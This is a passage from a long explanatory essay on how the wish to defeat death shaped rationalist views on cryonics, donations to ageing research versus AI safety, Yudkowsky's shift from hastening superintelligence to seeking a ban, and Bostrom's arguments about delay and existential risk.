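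The overlap was strongest among the most committed members. One reader analysed 822 of the 2011 responses and gave each person a score based on how long they had been in the community, how much of the Sequences they had read and how many points their posts had earned. People with high scores were more likely to name AI as the likeliest disaster and to have signed up for cryonics or be considering it, though they gave cryonics a lower chance of working.

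Alexander found the same odd pattern in the next two surveys. In 2013, experienced members gave cryonics a 15% chance of working on average and newcomers gave it 21%, but 13% of the experienced members had signed up and none of the newcomers had. He thought time on LessWrong might teach people to act on small chances if the possible benefit was large enough.

*LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen, raises the simpler possibility that the older members were already committed transhumanists with scientific training when they arrived, while the newer ones were ordinary readers who had enjoyed a Harry Potter story. It also quotes a commenter, Mitchell Porter, who found that the group averages hid the greater optimism of experienced members who had signed up. They gave cryonics a 26% chance, compared with 12% among experienced members who had not.

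Even so, people's estimates of the odds do not explain most of their behaviour. In 2016, 106 people answered that cryonics as currently practised would work, but only 14 of them had signed up. In the 2023 survey, people who had signed up gave a median chance of 17.5%, while people who were putting it off gave 30%, according to *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics*. Buying life insurance, filling in the forms and telling one's family are harder than agreeing with an argument on a website, and people in their twenties can easily put them off.

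### Oxford researchers and a wizard

Some leading researchers on AI risk did sign up for cryonics. In June 2013 British newspapers reported that three members of the Future of Humanity Institute had arranged to be preserved. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had chosen to have Alcor freeze only their heads, while Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the control of AI, had chosen to have the Cryonics Institute freeze his whole body. Bostrom was then writing *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the danger from AI, though nothing in the reports shows that his interest in one subject led to the other.

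Far more people encountered the case against death in fiction. Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in instalments from 2010 to 2015. Its Harry, whose adoptive father is a scientist, is appalled to find that wizards accept death. He argues with Dumbledore, the headmaster, who thinks a wise person eventually welcomes death. Harry replies that he wants to live one more day and will want the same tomorrow, so by mathematical induction he wants to live for ever.

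The turning point comes in chapter 45 of Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In J. K. Rowling's books, wizards drive off monsters called Dementors with a glowing animal, which they conjure by thinking of something happy. Yudkowsky's Harry works out that Dementors represent death, and that the usual spell works only because the wizard avoids thinking about death. He instead thinks of a future in which humanity has abolished death, and destroys the Dementor.

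The villain, Voldemort, doesn't want to die either, but he cares only about his own life. Near the end he forces Harry to swear a magical vow not to destroy the world. Harry then sets out to end death by using the Philosopher's Stone to heal everyone, but the vow prevents him from risking the world to do it.

About 60% of the people who took the 2014 LessWrong survey had read all of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* published by then. Donors who found MIRI through the novel did not necessarily share the view of death in it, since they may have read it for the humor or for the story of a clever boy who applies the scientific method to magic.

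### Kaufman's dissent

Plenty of people in these circles did not share the wish to defeat death. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer active in effective altruism, explained his doubts in a short post called *Not Very Anti-Death* (April 2012). He accepted that death is bad because it hurts the people left behind and takes away whatever joy the dead person would have had. But he pointed out that if the Earth can support only so many people, a world without death has no more people alive at any moment than a world where people die and others are born.

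Suppose the population limit is 10 billion. Over a thousand years, a world at that limit contains 10 trillion years of human life, whether 10 billion people live a thousand years each or about 125 billion people live eighty. If a year of life is equally good in both cases, the total value is the same. On this view, defeating death matters only to the extent that a year in a long life is better than a year in a short one.

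Kaufman could see why a world without death might be better. Nobody would watch their friends and family die, institutions would retain more knowledge, and people would have time to master difficult subjects and build very long friendships. But there would be far fewer children, and much less of human experience would be discovering things for the first time. Progress might also slow down if people found it hard to move on from what they had learned when they were young. He wasn't sure whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

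One reply to Kaufman is that the limit may not hold. Many transhumanists expected people to settle space or live as software. If there were then room for everyone, a longer life would add to the total without taking anyone else's place. Kaufman's argument would apply only until that point, which could still be a long time.

A deeper objection is that Kaufman's sum treats people as replaceable, so that the birth of one happy person can make up for the death of another. Taken literally, it would also seem to permit painlessly killing a hermit whom nobody would miss, provided that an equally happy person took his place. Almost everyone thinks that would be wrong, and an anti-deathist would say it is wrong because the hermit has lost his future and the new person's happiness does not compensate him. Kaufman could fairly answer that killing is wrong for other reasons, such as the hermit's rights,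 and that nobody violates such rights when an old man dies of heart failure. But he would still have to explain why the old man's own loss should stop counting when someone else is born.

Kaufman also directed his readers to Julia Galef, a writer and podcaster who had explained and defended the transhumanist view on LessWrong and on her own blog. So rationalists could dissent politely, and the survey figures suggest that dissent was common. In 2011, 36% of respondents rejected cryonics outright, as did 28% in 2016. Some presumably agreed with Kaufman, while others may have wanted very much to live but thought freezing would not help.

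### Should a donor fund ageing research or AI safety?

Kaufman saw a much larger difference between himself and Aubrey de Grey. When someone asked de Grey about existential risk, he replied that he had never been convinced that killing everyone at once was much worse than letting people keep dying on "a steady schedule of 150,000 per day". The second case allowed for more people in the long run, he said, "but so what?" Kaufman thought extinction was much worse because it would prevent all the happiness those future people would have had.

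This is the main philosophical disagreement behind a choice many rationalists faced, whether to donate to a charity like the SENS Research Foundation or to one like MIRI. A donor who agrees with de Grey has little reason to treat extinction as a special kind of disaster. A donor who agrees with Kaufman sees ageing as a problem within each generation and extinction as the loss of every future generation.

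But donors could also disagree about the facts. Ageing was certain to kill most people alive, whereas nobody knew when superintelligent AI would arrive or whether it would be dangerous. Biologists could measure their progress in mice, but a donor to MIRI had no comparable way to tell whether the money had made anyone safer. Someone who hoped that a friendly superintelligence would cure ageing could also easily die before it arrived. In 2011 the median respondent expected the Singularity in 2080, when the average respondent would have been 96.

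On the other side, an AI that killed everyone would make ageing research worthless, while a friendly one might finish that research in a few years. Ageing research was also more likely to attract other funding eventually, since everyone grows old and a drug that slowed ageing would be very profitable. This argument seemed weaker to people who had watched de Grey struggle to raise funds.

The argument that AI would solve ageing anyway is much stronger if AI is close. By 2022 the median date respondents gave for AI was 2043, when the average respondent would be 51. Someone who expects this has good reason to care more about whether AI goes well than about any treatment now in the laboratory, even if all they want is to live longer.

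In practice, rationalists who gave to AI or life-extension groups mostly chose AI. Respondents to the 2012 survey had given an average of $309 in the past year to the Singularity Institute and its offshoot for teaching rationality, and $13 to charities working on ageing. Respondents in 2016 reported giving $141,793 to MIRI, about fifteen times the $9,429 they gave to the SENS Research Foundation. Dividing these totals by the average gifts implies that 100 people had given to MIRI and 17 to SENS.

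Many of these readers thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that someone alive would reach 1,000, but almost none of them gave money to make it happen. This doesn't settle which cause deserved the money, because Yudkowsky founded both LessWrong and the institute, and the site's readers had heard much more about his charity than about de Grey's. But they were not simply giving to whatever the site promoted, since the largest named recipient by far was the Against Malaria Foundation, with $483,935.

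### Longevity among rationalists today

Campaigners against ageing still organise close to the rationalist community. In spring 2025, Vitalist Bay, a programme of events, ran for about two months in Berkeley, apparently at Lighthaven, the conference campus run by the operators of LessWrong. Its founders, Nathan Cheng and Adam Gries, had earlier started Vitalism, a movement which holds that death is humanity's central problem and that governments as well as scientists should make defeating it a priority. They hoped to find recruits among the region's many technologists. Lighthaven rents space to many kinds of groups, so the choice of venue suggests overlapping social circles more than a shared cause.

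Cryonics has grown slowly. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation, about 2,500 people worldwide had signed up by 2016, and 47 of them, almost 2%, were LessWrong survey respondents. *Cryonics Chances* (Hanson, 2024) put the worldwide total at about 4,000. Hanson found this number absurdly small, since roughly 30% of his followers and 10% of his undergraduates told him that cryonics made sense for them.

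## Why did Yudkowsky turn from hastening the Singularity to warning about it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible in the 1990s and wanted governments to forbid it in 2025, though he hated death just as much at both times. He changed his position because he stopped assuming that any superintelligence would be good. Between 2000 and 2003, he came to believe that people who built one without extraordinary care would probably destroy the world.

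### The case for haste

In a post headed *Sites* on 18 November 1996, the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians about his new essay, "Staring into the Singularity". It included what he called the interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay opened with the question of what would happen to the doubling of computer speeds every two years once AIs were doing the research. Papworth (2005) later copied this question onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

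Suppose two years of research double the speed of computers, and the researchers run on those computers. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so all the doublings together take less than four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ …). This assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last and that nobody has to wait for a factory to make the new chips. A reader who accepted this argument would expect almost everything people hoped for from technology, including an end to ageing, to follow soon after the first human-level AI.

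Yudkowsky explained why he wanted to hasten the Singularity in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of what supporters of the Singularity believed. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to stop it. Delay would condemn many people then living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way.

The arithmetic takes one line:

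150,000 deaths a day × 365 days = 54,750,000 deaths a year

If a superintelligence would end death on the day it arrived, each year of delay would mean about 55 million deaths, and bringing the date forward by an hour would save more than 6,000 lives.

He had grown up with this kind of calculation. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs off the market but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. The victims of a bad drug are easy to identify, but hardly anyone notices the people who die waiting for a good one. The deaths-per-day argument applies the same reasoning to deaths from all causes.

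Yudkowsky had a second reason to hurry. During an argument in 1997 or 1998 about whether people could defend themselves against weapons made with nanotechnology, he realised that humanity might not survive. He had already wanted to build AI at full speed, and now he wanted to build it before nanotechnology arrived. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, because he thought that was the likely deadline for beating more destructive technologies. That March he wished another list member luck in preventing a war fought with nanotechnology, but said the task was hopeless in the long run. He wanted the war held off for at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, which he needed to run his AI.

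It is hard to tell how much the daily deaths contributed to Yudkowsky's hurry. In a passage quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he wrote that from an altruistic point of view he didn't care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was rushing because humanity might wipe itself out first, and he gave it no more than a 30% chance of avoiding that. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about his grandparents. The deaths were clearly a reason for wanting a Singularity at all, but the fear of nanotechnology probably had more influence on his deadlines. His forecasts were badly wrong. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and critics of his record have questioned how far people should rely on his later predictions, as in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

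### The hidden premise

Both reasons for haste fail if the superintelligence itself kills people. Yudkowsky thought he had ruled this out because he assumed, as he later put it in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality".

By 1997 he had an argument for it, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose there is a probability *p* that life has a meaning. If it has none, all outcomes are equally good, and it makes no difference whether anyone builds a superintelligence. The expected value of building one is therefore

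*p* × (the gain if life has a meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term disappears, so people should act as if life has a meaning. Since humans have never agreed on what that meaning is, they need a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who objects that the machine might kill everyone is claiming either that killing everyone is right or that nothing is right, and in the second case the objection has no force.

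Dropping the second term is fine, but it is a mistake to assume that there are only two possibilities. Human lives could matter enormously to humans, and a machine could understand this perfectly without caring. Bostrom had made almost the same point to Yudkowsky in December 1998.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that everyone could share. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. So although death angered him, preventing it was not yet his highest aim. He cared more about doing whatever was objectively right, and he trusted a superintelligence to determine what that was.

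### What he told the Extropians in January 2001

The best evidence that Yudkowsky changed his mind is a message he sent to the Extropians list on 16 January 2001. He was replying to Jim Fehlinger, another member, who had written that Yudkowsky did not care what happened to humanity as long as it survived long enough to create a superintelligence. Yudkowsky listed three beliefs he had held since the day he first heard the word "Singularity", and three that had changed.

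Yudkowsky still believed that one of the main moral reasons for the Singularity was to stop the 150,000 deaths a day. He also still believed that humanity and the Singularity had no conflict of interest, and that people should discard any part of human nature that turned out to be a bad idea.

Among other changes, Yudkowsky now thought individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity. He also accepted that making a superintelligence friendly could take additional effort, which he had previously denied. He now expected the Singularity in 2008 instead of 2025.

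Yudkowsky was answering someone who had called him indifferent to people, which gave him a reason to put human lives at the top of the list. But he also used the same figure in December 2001, after two list members had each lost a parent. He wrote that each of the 150,000 people who died every day was as real as the parents they had lost, and said again that he intended to keep his grandparents alive.

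The third change was that Yudkowsky expected the machine seventeen years sooner than before. He went on trying to build it, although he had just accepted that it might be dangerous and someone in that position might well have wanted more time.

### From backup plan to full stop

In September 2008 Yudkowsky described these years in a series of essays, later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. He writes about his younger selves in the third person, under names like "Eliezer1997". The essays are much more detailed than the 2001 message but less reliable, because he worked from memory and found it too painful to reread his old writing.

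Yudkowsky recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that people might want an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. He could have dismissed this, since his own theory implied that nothing would then be right or wrong, but he thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die. Atkins was helping out of altruism, and Yudkowsky felt he should not come to regret it. So Yudkowsky began working on how to give an AI a backup morality, and for the first time had to think about how to specify one in detail.

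That work led to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which described the design features that would make an AI benevolent and how its psychology might differ from a human's. Less than three years earlier, Yudkowsky had warned Bostrom against building human values into a machine.

Yudkowsky recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that in 2001 he treated his work on Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. But in January of that year he told the mailing list that his "default assumption" had moved from objective morality to Friendly AI. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised that April, is closer to his later memory. He still thought a superintelligent machine would probably be super-ethical, though he no longer knew whether its ethics would include anything like kindness. He seems to have been undecided for much of the year.

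His strategy hardly changed. He dropped the idea of an open-source AI project but repeated his old arguments against controlling technology, and he still planned to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. He later blamed this on changing his mind gradually. As he went from certainty to 10% doubt and then to 20%, he could repair his plans a little at a time, whereas a single big shock might have made him start again.

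Yudkowsky's views changed sharply in late 2002. According to a summary of *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he saw his mistakes when he imagined an optimisation process, an idea that came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. Such a process need not think like a person, and it has no reason to ask whether its goal is a good one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back at his 1997 proposal for an AI and seeing that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to do this. The institute's cancellation of Flare, its programming language for AI, in 2003 fits this account.

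Yudkowsky also became more open to slower routes to the Singularity. In 1998 he had refused to wait for people with enhanced brains, because the world might not last that long and he trusted humans even less than AIs. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and would contribute his own ideas if someone provided at least $100 million a year.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, disputed the new strategy in comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a small group that insisted on friendliness first would lose the race and have no effect on the future. He preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if it was not certain to be safe. Yudkowsky answered that other AI researchers wanted to press ahead without understanding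 even the basic problems he had already worked out, which looked to him like "automatic killers". He said people could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and how much time they had.

Legg's objection is a good one, and it does not depend on machines being kind. It may be better to build a fairly safe machine first than to let someone else build a dangerous one first. But this gives a group reason to hurry only if its own machine is likely enough to be safe, and Yudkowsky no longer believed that about any design he knew of.

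### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky gave the name Coherent Extrapolated Volition to his proposal that a friendly superintelligence should act on people's better-informed wishes where those wishes agree. One reader of his 2008 essay defended the idea by arguing that people who now want incompatible futures might agree once they had heard all the arguments. Another asked how any machine could please both Luddites and technophiles.

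One of the constants in Yudkowsky's 2001 message was his belief, held since 1996, that humanity and the Singularity had no conflict of interest. Under the proposal, the machine's builders had to make that true by tying its goals to people's own wishes. Such a machine would abolish death only if people wanted it to. Yudkowsky had little doubt that they would on reflection. Leon Kass would presumably have disagreed, since he called the conquest of ageing a siren song.

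### His brother's death

In November 2004 Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Yudkowsky wrote an essay in response, and a passage quoted in *Not Very Anti-Death* returns to his arithmetic from 2000. He converted 150,000 deaths a day into 1.8 a second and 55 million a year. At that rate, as many people died every half hour as in the attack on the World Trade Center, and as many died every minute as were in cryonic storage. He calculated that twenty thousand people had died while he wrote the essay, which took about three hours.

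By then Yudkowsky had given up building a superintelligence as fast as possible, but he clearly still hated death and felt a sense of urgency. He wrote that he welcomed the response of one acquaintance, who had said on hearing the news that they would have to work faster. Between 2000 and 2004, though, the work had changed from building a superintelligence to finding out how to build one that would not kill people.

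*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky donated $1,800 to the Singularity Institute, following a Jewish custom of giving to charity after a death. He suggested that other bereaved transhumanists also support an anti-death charity, and recommended Aubrey de Grey's Methuselah Foundation to anyone who objected to the institute. He regarded a charity for safe AI as a charity against death, which is the most direct link between the two causes in his own writing.

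Four years later, he still thought first of death and old age when he considered the misfortunes people face.

Yudkowsky wanted to defeat death both when he sought to hasten the Singularity and when he later sought a ban, so that motive cannot explain why he changed his position. The explanation has to come from what he believed about machines. Watkins concludes that Yudkowsky was never really writing about AI, only "about and against death". *Varieties of Doom* makes the milder claim that the quest to defeat death drives the LessWrong community as a whole. Both are partly right about the motive.

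### From evading regulation to demanding it

Yudkowsky took much longer to change his mind about regulating AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* he told supporters to be ready to oppose regulation, or to evade it if it passed, and said the project could move to Australia or China if necessary. He thought slowing a dangerous technology in democracies would hand it to rogue states and terrorists.

His fear of AI did not soon change this opinion. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a 2016 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he said he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long when computers were everywhere. For about two decades after 2002, his plan was for careful people to solve the problem of friendliness and then build a superintelligence themselves.

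By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to solve the alignment problem in time. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, he called in a 2023 *Time* article for a total halt to the development of the most powerful AI, enforced by international agreement. He wrote that if he could write the law freely, he might make one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Such AIs might help people live longer, but he would give up even that exception if it complicated the ban.

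Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth, and they want a worldwide ban on building one. They still want humanity to build one eventually, when people know how to do so safely.

Someone who wants to abolish death can consistently support such a ban, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would defeat that goal. The ban would also allow ordinary medical research to continue, and people who expected to die before it ended could still choose cryonics if they thought it might work. But this is little comfort to an eighty-year-old who might have lived if a friendly superintelligence had arrived soon.

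### Does hating death settle how fast to go?

The LessWrong post *Why safety is not safe* argues against caution using almost the same figures as Yudkowsky's essay on his brother. It argues that more than fifty million people die every year for lack of progress, and that people overlook these deaths because they react much more strongly to a violent death than to a slow one.

A simple calculation can test whether these deaths are enough to decide the matter. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that building a superintelligence today has a probability *p* of killing them all. Hurrying then costs *p* × 8 billion lives on average. Suppose also that a friendly superintelligence would end death at once and that waiting would remove the danger completely. Waiting costs 55 million lives a year, so the longest delay worth accepting is

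*p* × 8 billion ÷ 55 million ≈ 146 × *p* years

If the chance of disaster is 1%, it is worth delaying the Singularity by about a year and a half. At 10% the worthwhile delay is about fifteen years, and at 50% it is seventy-three. The young Yudkowsky put the chance at zero, which left no reason to wait even a day. He now puts it close to one, which would justify a delay longer than most people now alive will live, so he should accept almost any delay. He could have reached both conclusions while hating death equally.

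The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that waiting removes the danger. If nobody used the time to make AI safer, 55 million people would die each year of the delay for no benefit. If another technology might destroy humanity in the meantime, as Yudkowsky feared in 2000, the expected loss would be even greater. The calculation also gives equal weight to the deaths of a child and a ninety-year-old. Bostrom's 2026 reply to the book examines the timing in much greater detail.

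Most of the disagreements among people who had known Yudkowsky since the 1990s concern these assumptions about AI, not the badness of death.

Ray Kurzweil thinks progress accelerates so regularly that the Singularity is inevitable and near, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He expected it by about 2045. Someone who believes this has little reason to hasten AI but good reason to look after their health. *The Singularity Is Far*, a review of his best-known book, reports that he took hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of living to see it.

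Robin Hanson still doubted, as he had in 1996, that one project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. MIRI later published his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the subject as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread through the economy, as they had with earlier technologies. If he is right, people will have time to notice and correct a dangerous AI, and a long halt would help much less.

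Max More made the most general case against halting technology. In 2004 he and others at the Extropy Institute drew up the proactionary principle in response to the precautionary principle, which in its strict versions forbids a new technology until its makers show that it is safe. More wanted anyone proposing a restriction to weigh its harms, including the benefits people would lose, as carefully as the dangers of the technology. He also wanted restrictions to be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the danger. Since 2023 he has opposed pausing AI, partly because, he argues, a pause would delay treatments that could save people now ageing.

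More's principle would allow a ban if a superintelligence were very likely to kill everyone, because a ban would then be proportionate, even after counting the 55 million deaths a year. More opposes a ban because he thinks the danger is speculative. He had worried about the values of superintelligent machines in 1996. But he doubted that AI would jump suddenly to superintelligence when he debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 1998, around the time of *Singularity Analysis*.

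Yudkowsky's disagreement with Aubrey de Grey was about values. At 150,000 deaths a day, 8 billion people would die in 146 years, and de Grey doubted that losing them all at once would be much worse. Even as a teenager, Yudkowsky had thought the sudden loss far worse. He later summed up his belief at the time as "Lives could be lost, but not the Future."

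## How did the hope of ending death change the value placed on the future?

Yudkowsky and de Grey disagreed about extinction mainly because they disagreed about whether people who do not exist yet count morally. In 2003 Nick Bostrom worked out what each view implies for the speed of technological progress. Safety matters far more than speed if future generations count. For those who count only people now alive, the priority depends on whether any of them might escape death from old age.

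### People who might never exist

*How important is population ethics* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, gives the example of Linda, who would have had a happy life but never existed because her would-be parents never met. On an impersonal view, the world is worse without her because it contains one fewer good life, while on a person-affecting view it is no worse because there is nobody for whom it is worse. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, but conceded that person-affecting principles are "not obviously mistaken".

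The best-known impersonal view is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, explains that on this view, creating someone who has fifty happy years is as good as giving an existing person fifty more happy years. Jeff Kaufman's argument that new people can make up for the dead depends on the same premise.

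Person-affecting views leave out more people than one might expect, because almost anything a person does eventually affects who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. Within a few generations, this leads to a different set of people, hardly any of whom would have existed whatever we chose. The philosopher Michael Plant concludes that altruists should concentrate on long-lived creatures that already exist, including dogs but not chickens. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) disputes this, on the grounds that there may be astronomically many future people who will exist whatever we do. If Plant is right, someone with a person-affecting view has little reason to care about the year 3000 unless somebody now alive might see it.

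### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the impersonal side and asked how many lives a settled universe could hold. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. He took an estimate that advanced nanotechnology could turn the resources around one star into a computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If computers can run human minds, the sum is:

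10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds for each star

10²⁵ × 10¹³ = 10³⁸ minds at a time

Counting a life as roughly a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

For readers who doubted that a computer could run a mind, Bostrom made a much lower estimate. If each star supported ten billion biological people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people. On that estimate, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives, compared with the 1.8 deaths a second that Yudkowsky had counted among the living.

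These figures look like an overwhelming argument for haste. Bringing settlement forward by a single second would create more lives than any charity could hope to save. But Bostrom pointed out that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than decades. Taking one billion years as a cautious figure, a one-percentage-point improvement in the chance of ever settling the galaxies is worth

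1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

of settled life. Bostrom's own exchange rate is that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. For a total utilitarian, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The size of the future population doesn't affect this comparison. Doubling the number of people around each star doubles both the loss from a delay and the loss from extinction, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio is also the same if all of those people die at eighty.

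Bostrom argued that many people who are not utilitarians should agree. They only have to accept that a good life doesn't count for less because it comes later or because many other people also have good lives, and even these conditions can be relaxed a little. Later writers have mostly kept his conclusion, but *Astronomical waste* notes that they usually use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value that extinction would destroy, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delay.

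Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth millions of years only if humanity would be fairly safe once it got through the present danger. If it faced a 10% risk of extinction every century for ever, it could expect to last about nine more centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 9% would add only about ten years. Humanity might become fairly safe, since one disaster could hardly destroy a civilisation spread over thousands of stars, but the argument depends on this further claim about the future.

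### If people now alive could see it

Bostrom then asked what utilitarians should do if they hold a person-affecting view, caring only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of these people could live to see the galaxies settled, each would lose about forty years of life on average to extinction, or 240 billion years across six billion people. Bostrom considered this loss comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. By this reasoning, such utilitarians should take existential risk very seriously, but might reasonably work on something else.

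He then brought in life extension. A Singularity might arrive within people's natural lifetimes, or nanotechnology might allow doctors to halt and reverse ageing. He cited Vinge, Kurzweil, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec as thinking such developments fairly likely within decades, but his argument required a much lower probability than theirs. He argued that technological forecasts have been so unreliable that nobody should put the chance below about 1%.

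A 1% chance of living for a million years adds 10,000 years to someone's life expectancy, 250 times the forty years they would otherwise lose. Bostrom suggested that future technology might offer new ways to turn wealth into well-being, such as greater mental powers and longer lives. He was responding to the doubt that great wealth would do people much good, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money.

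A person-affecting utilitarian who accepts this wants both humanity and the people now alive to survive, and these aims can conflict. A woman who dies of old age in 2040 gains nothing if her descendants settle the galaxy. Bostrom concluded that such a utilitarian should emphasise speed, and weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

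This passage describes the trade-off behind the later dispute over when to build superintelligence. People in that dispute disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much safer waiting would make things, and how long people would live if all went well. Weighing the trade-off requires estimates of all three, but in 2003 Bostrom gave no numbers for the risk or for what waiting would gain. He first modelled the trade-off in 2026, from a person-affecting perspective, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The passage is also unusually good evidence that one set of ideas influenced the other, because Bostrom argues openly from the prospect of much longer lives to a conclusion about how fast technology should advance.

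### What extinction takes from each person

People who didn't age could still die from accidents, violence and some diseases. In the United States, thirty-year-olds have about a 0.13% chance of dying within a year. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 770 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0013). They would have a 27% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

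Gustafsson and Kosonen then ask when most of a thirty-year-old's expected future lies more than a century away. Let *q* be the chance that an anti-ageing treatment works for this person. If it does, about 94 of their expected years fall within the next century and about 676 after it. If it doesn't, they have about fifty years left. The distant years outweigh the near ones when

676*q* > 94*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

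which is true once *q* is above about 8%. Median respondents to several LessWrong surveys gave a 10% chance that somebody then alive would reach 1,000, although the chance for any particular reader must be lower.

A thirty-year-old with a 10% chance of successful treatment would lose 122 expected years to extinction instead of fifty. That is a large increase, but not an astronomical one. To expect to live a million years, a person would need an annual risk of death of no more than one in a million. Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that anti-ageing treatments alone could reduce the risk that far, but they think uploading might, especially if a person could survive as many copies at once.

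People who expect only ordinary lifespans also have a strong reason to fear extinction. Lewis points out that extinction would cause 7.6 billion premature deaths, so even a fairly small reduction in the risk could be very good value on a person-affecting view.

Longer lives also make delay more harmful, since someone who dies of old age the year before the treatment arrives loses about 770 years. A person who hopes to live for centuries therefore has more reason to fear a catastrophe and more reason to hurry, and cannot tell from that hope alone which reason is stronger.

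### Would a very long life become tedious?

Death takes more from someone who would have lived longer only if the extra years would have been worth living. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would not stay worth living. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has lived for 342 years with the help of an elixir. She has been 42 for three centuries, and everything that could interest a woman of her character has already happened to her. Bored and indifferent, she refuses another dose and dies.

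Williams thought that anyone whose character stayed the same for long enough would run out of things that mattered to them. A person could avoid this by changing, but might then become so different that the later person's happiness was no longer what they had hoped for. He still accepted that death is an evil, and did not argue that people should be content to die at eighty.

Life-extension supporters knew this argument well. A 1991 reply to Williams in Alcor's magazine, Cryonics, objected that Makropulos had failed to grow. It argued that a person could change their values, abilities and body almost beyond recognition by the year 5220 and still be the same person, so long as each stage grew out of the one before. The article was less persuasive when it blamed boredom on laziness. It also noted that Williams had moved to Berkeley and expressed the hope that he would not join any committee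 that regulated cryonics.

The most ambitious reply was *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a theory of what people might enjoy forever. It started from the pleasure of solving a complicated problem for the first time. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can have a lot of fun working out the solution, but much less fun solving it again. A more intelligent mind would tire of such puzzles sooner, because it would notice sooner that they were all alike. But Yudkowsky thought it would gain many more new puzzles than it lost, just as people have interests that no ape could share.

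He doubted that abstract puzzles would satisfy anyone for a million years, so he proposed redesigning people's emotions to make them care about each stage of an ever-growing range of problems and games. He rejected "blissing out", meaning direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre. He also worried about altruism, since nobody in a safe world would need to save a loved one's life, and suggested that people might help each other win difficult games instead. He admitted that he could not prove mathematically that the supply of fun grows with intelligence.

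In 2002, members of the Extropians list were discussing what to do after using every available atom as efficiently as possible. One suggested inventing new art until it became uninteresting and then pressing "the suspend button until your protons decay". Yudkowsky replied "You have fun" and linked to his essay, which he later replaced with a much longer series on LessWrong.

If Yudkowsky was right, extinction would destroy lives far better than any lived so far. But the survival of intelligent life would not be enough. He thought a superintelligence that filled the galaxies with minds in unchanging bliss would waste most of what the future could offer. That gave him another reason to care what goals an AI had.

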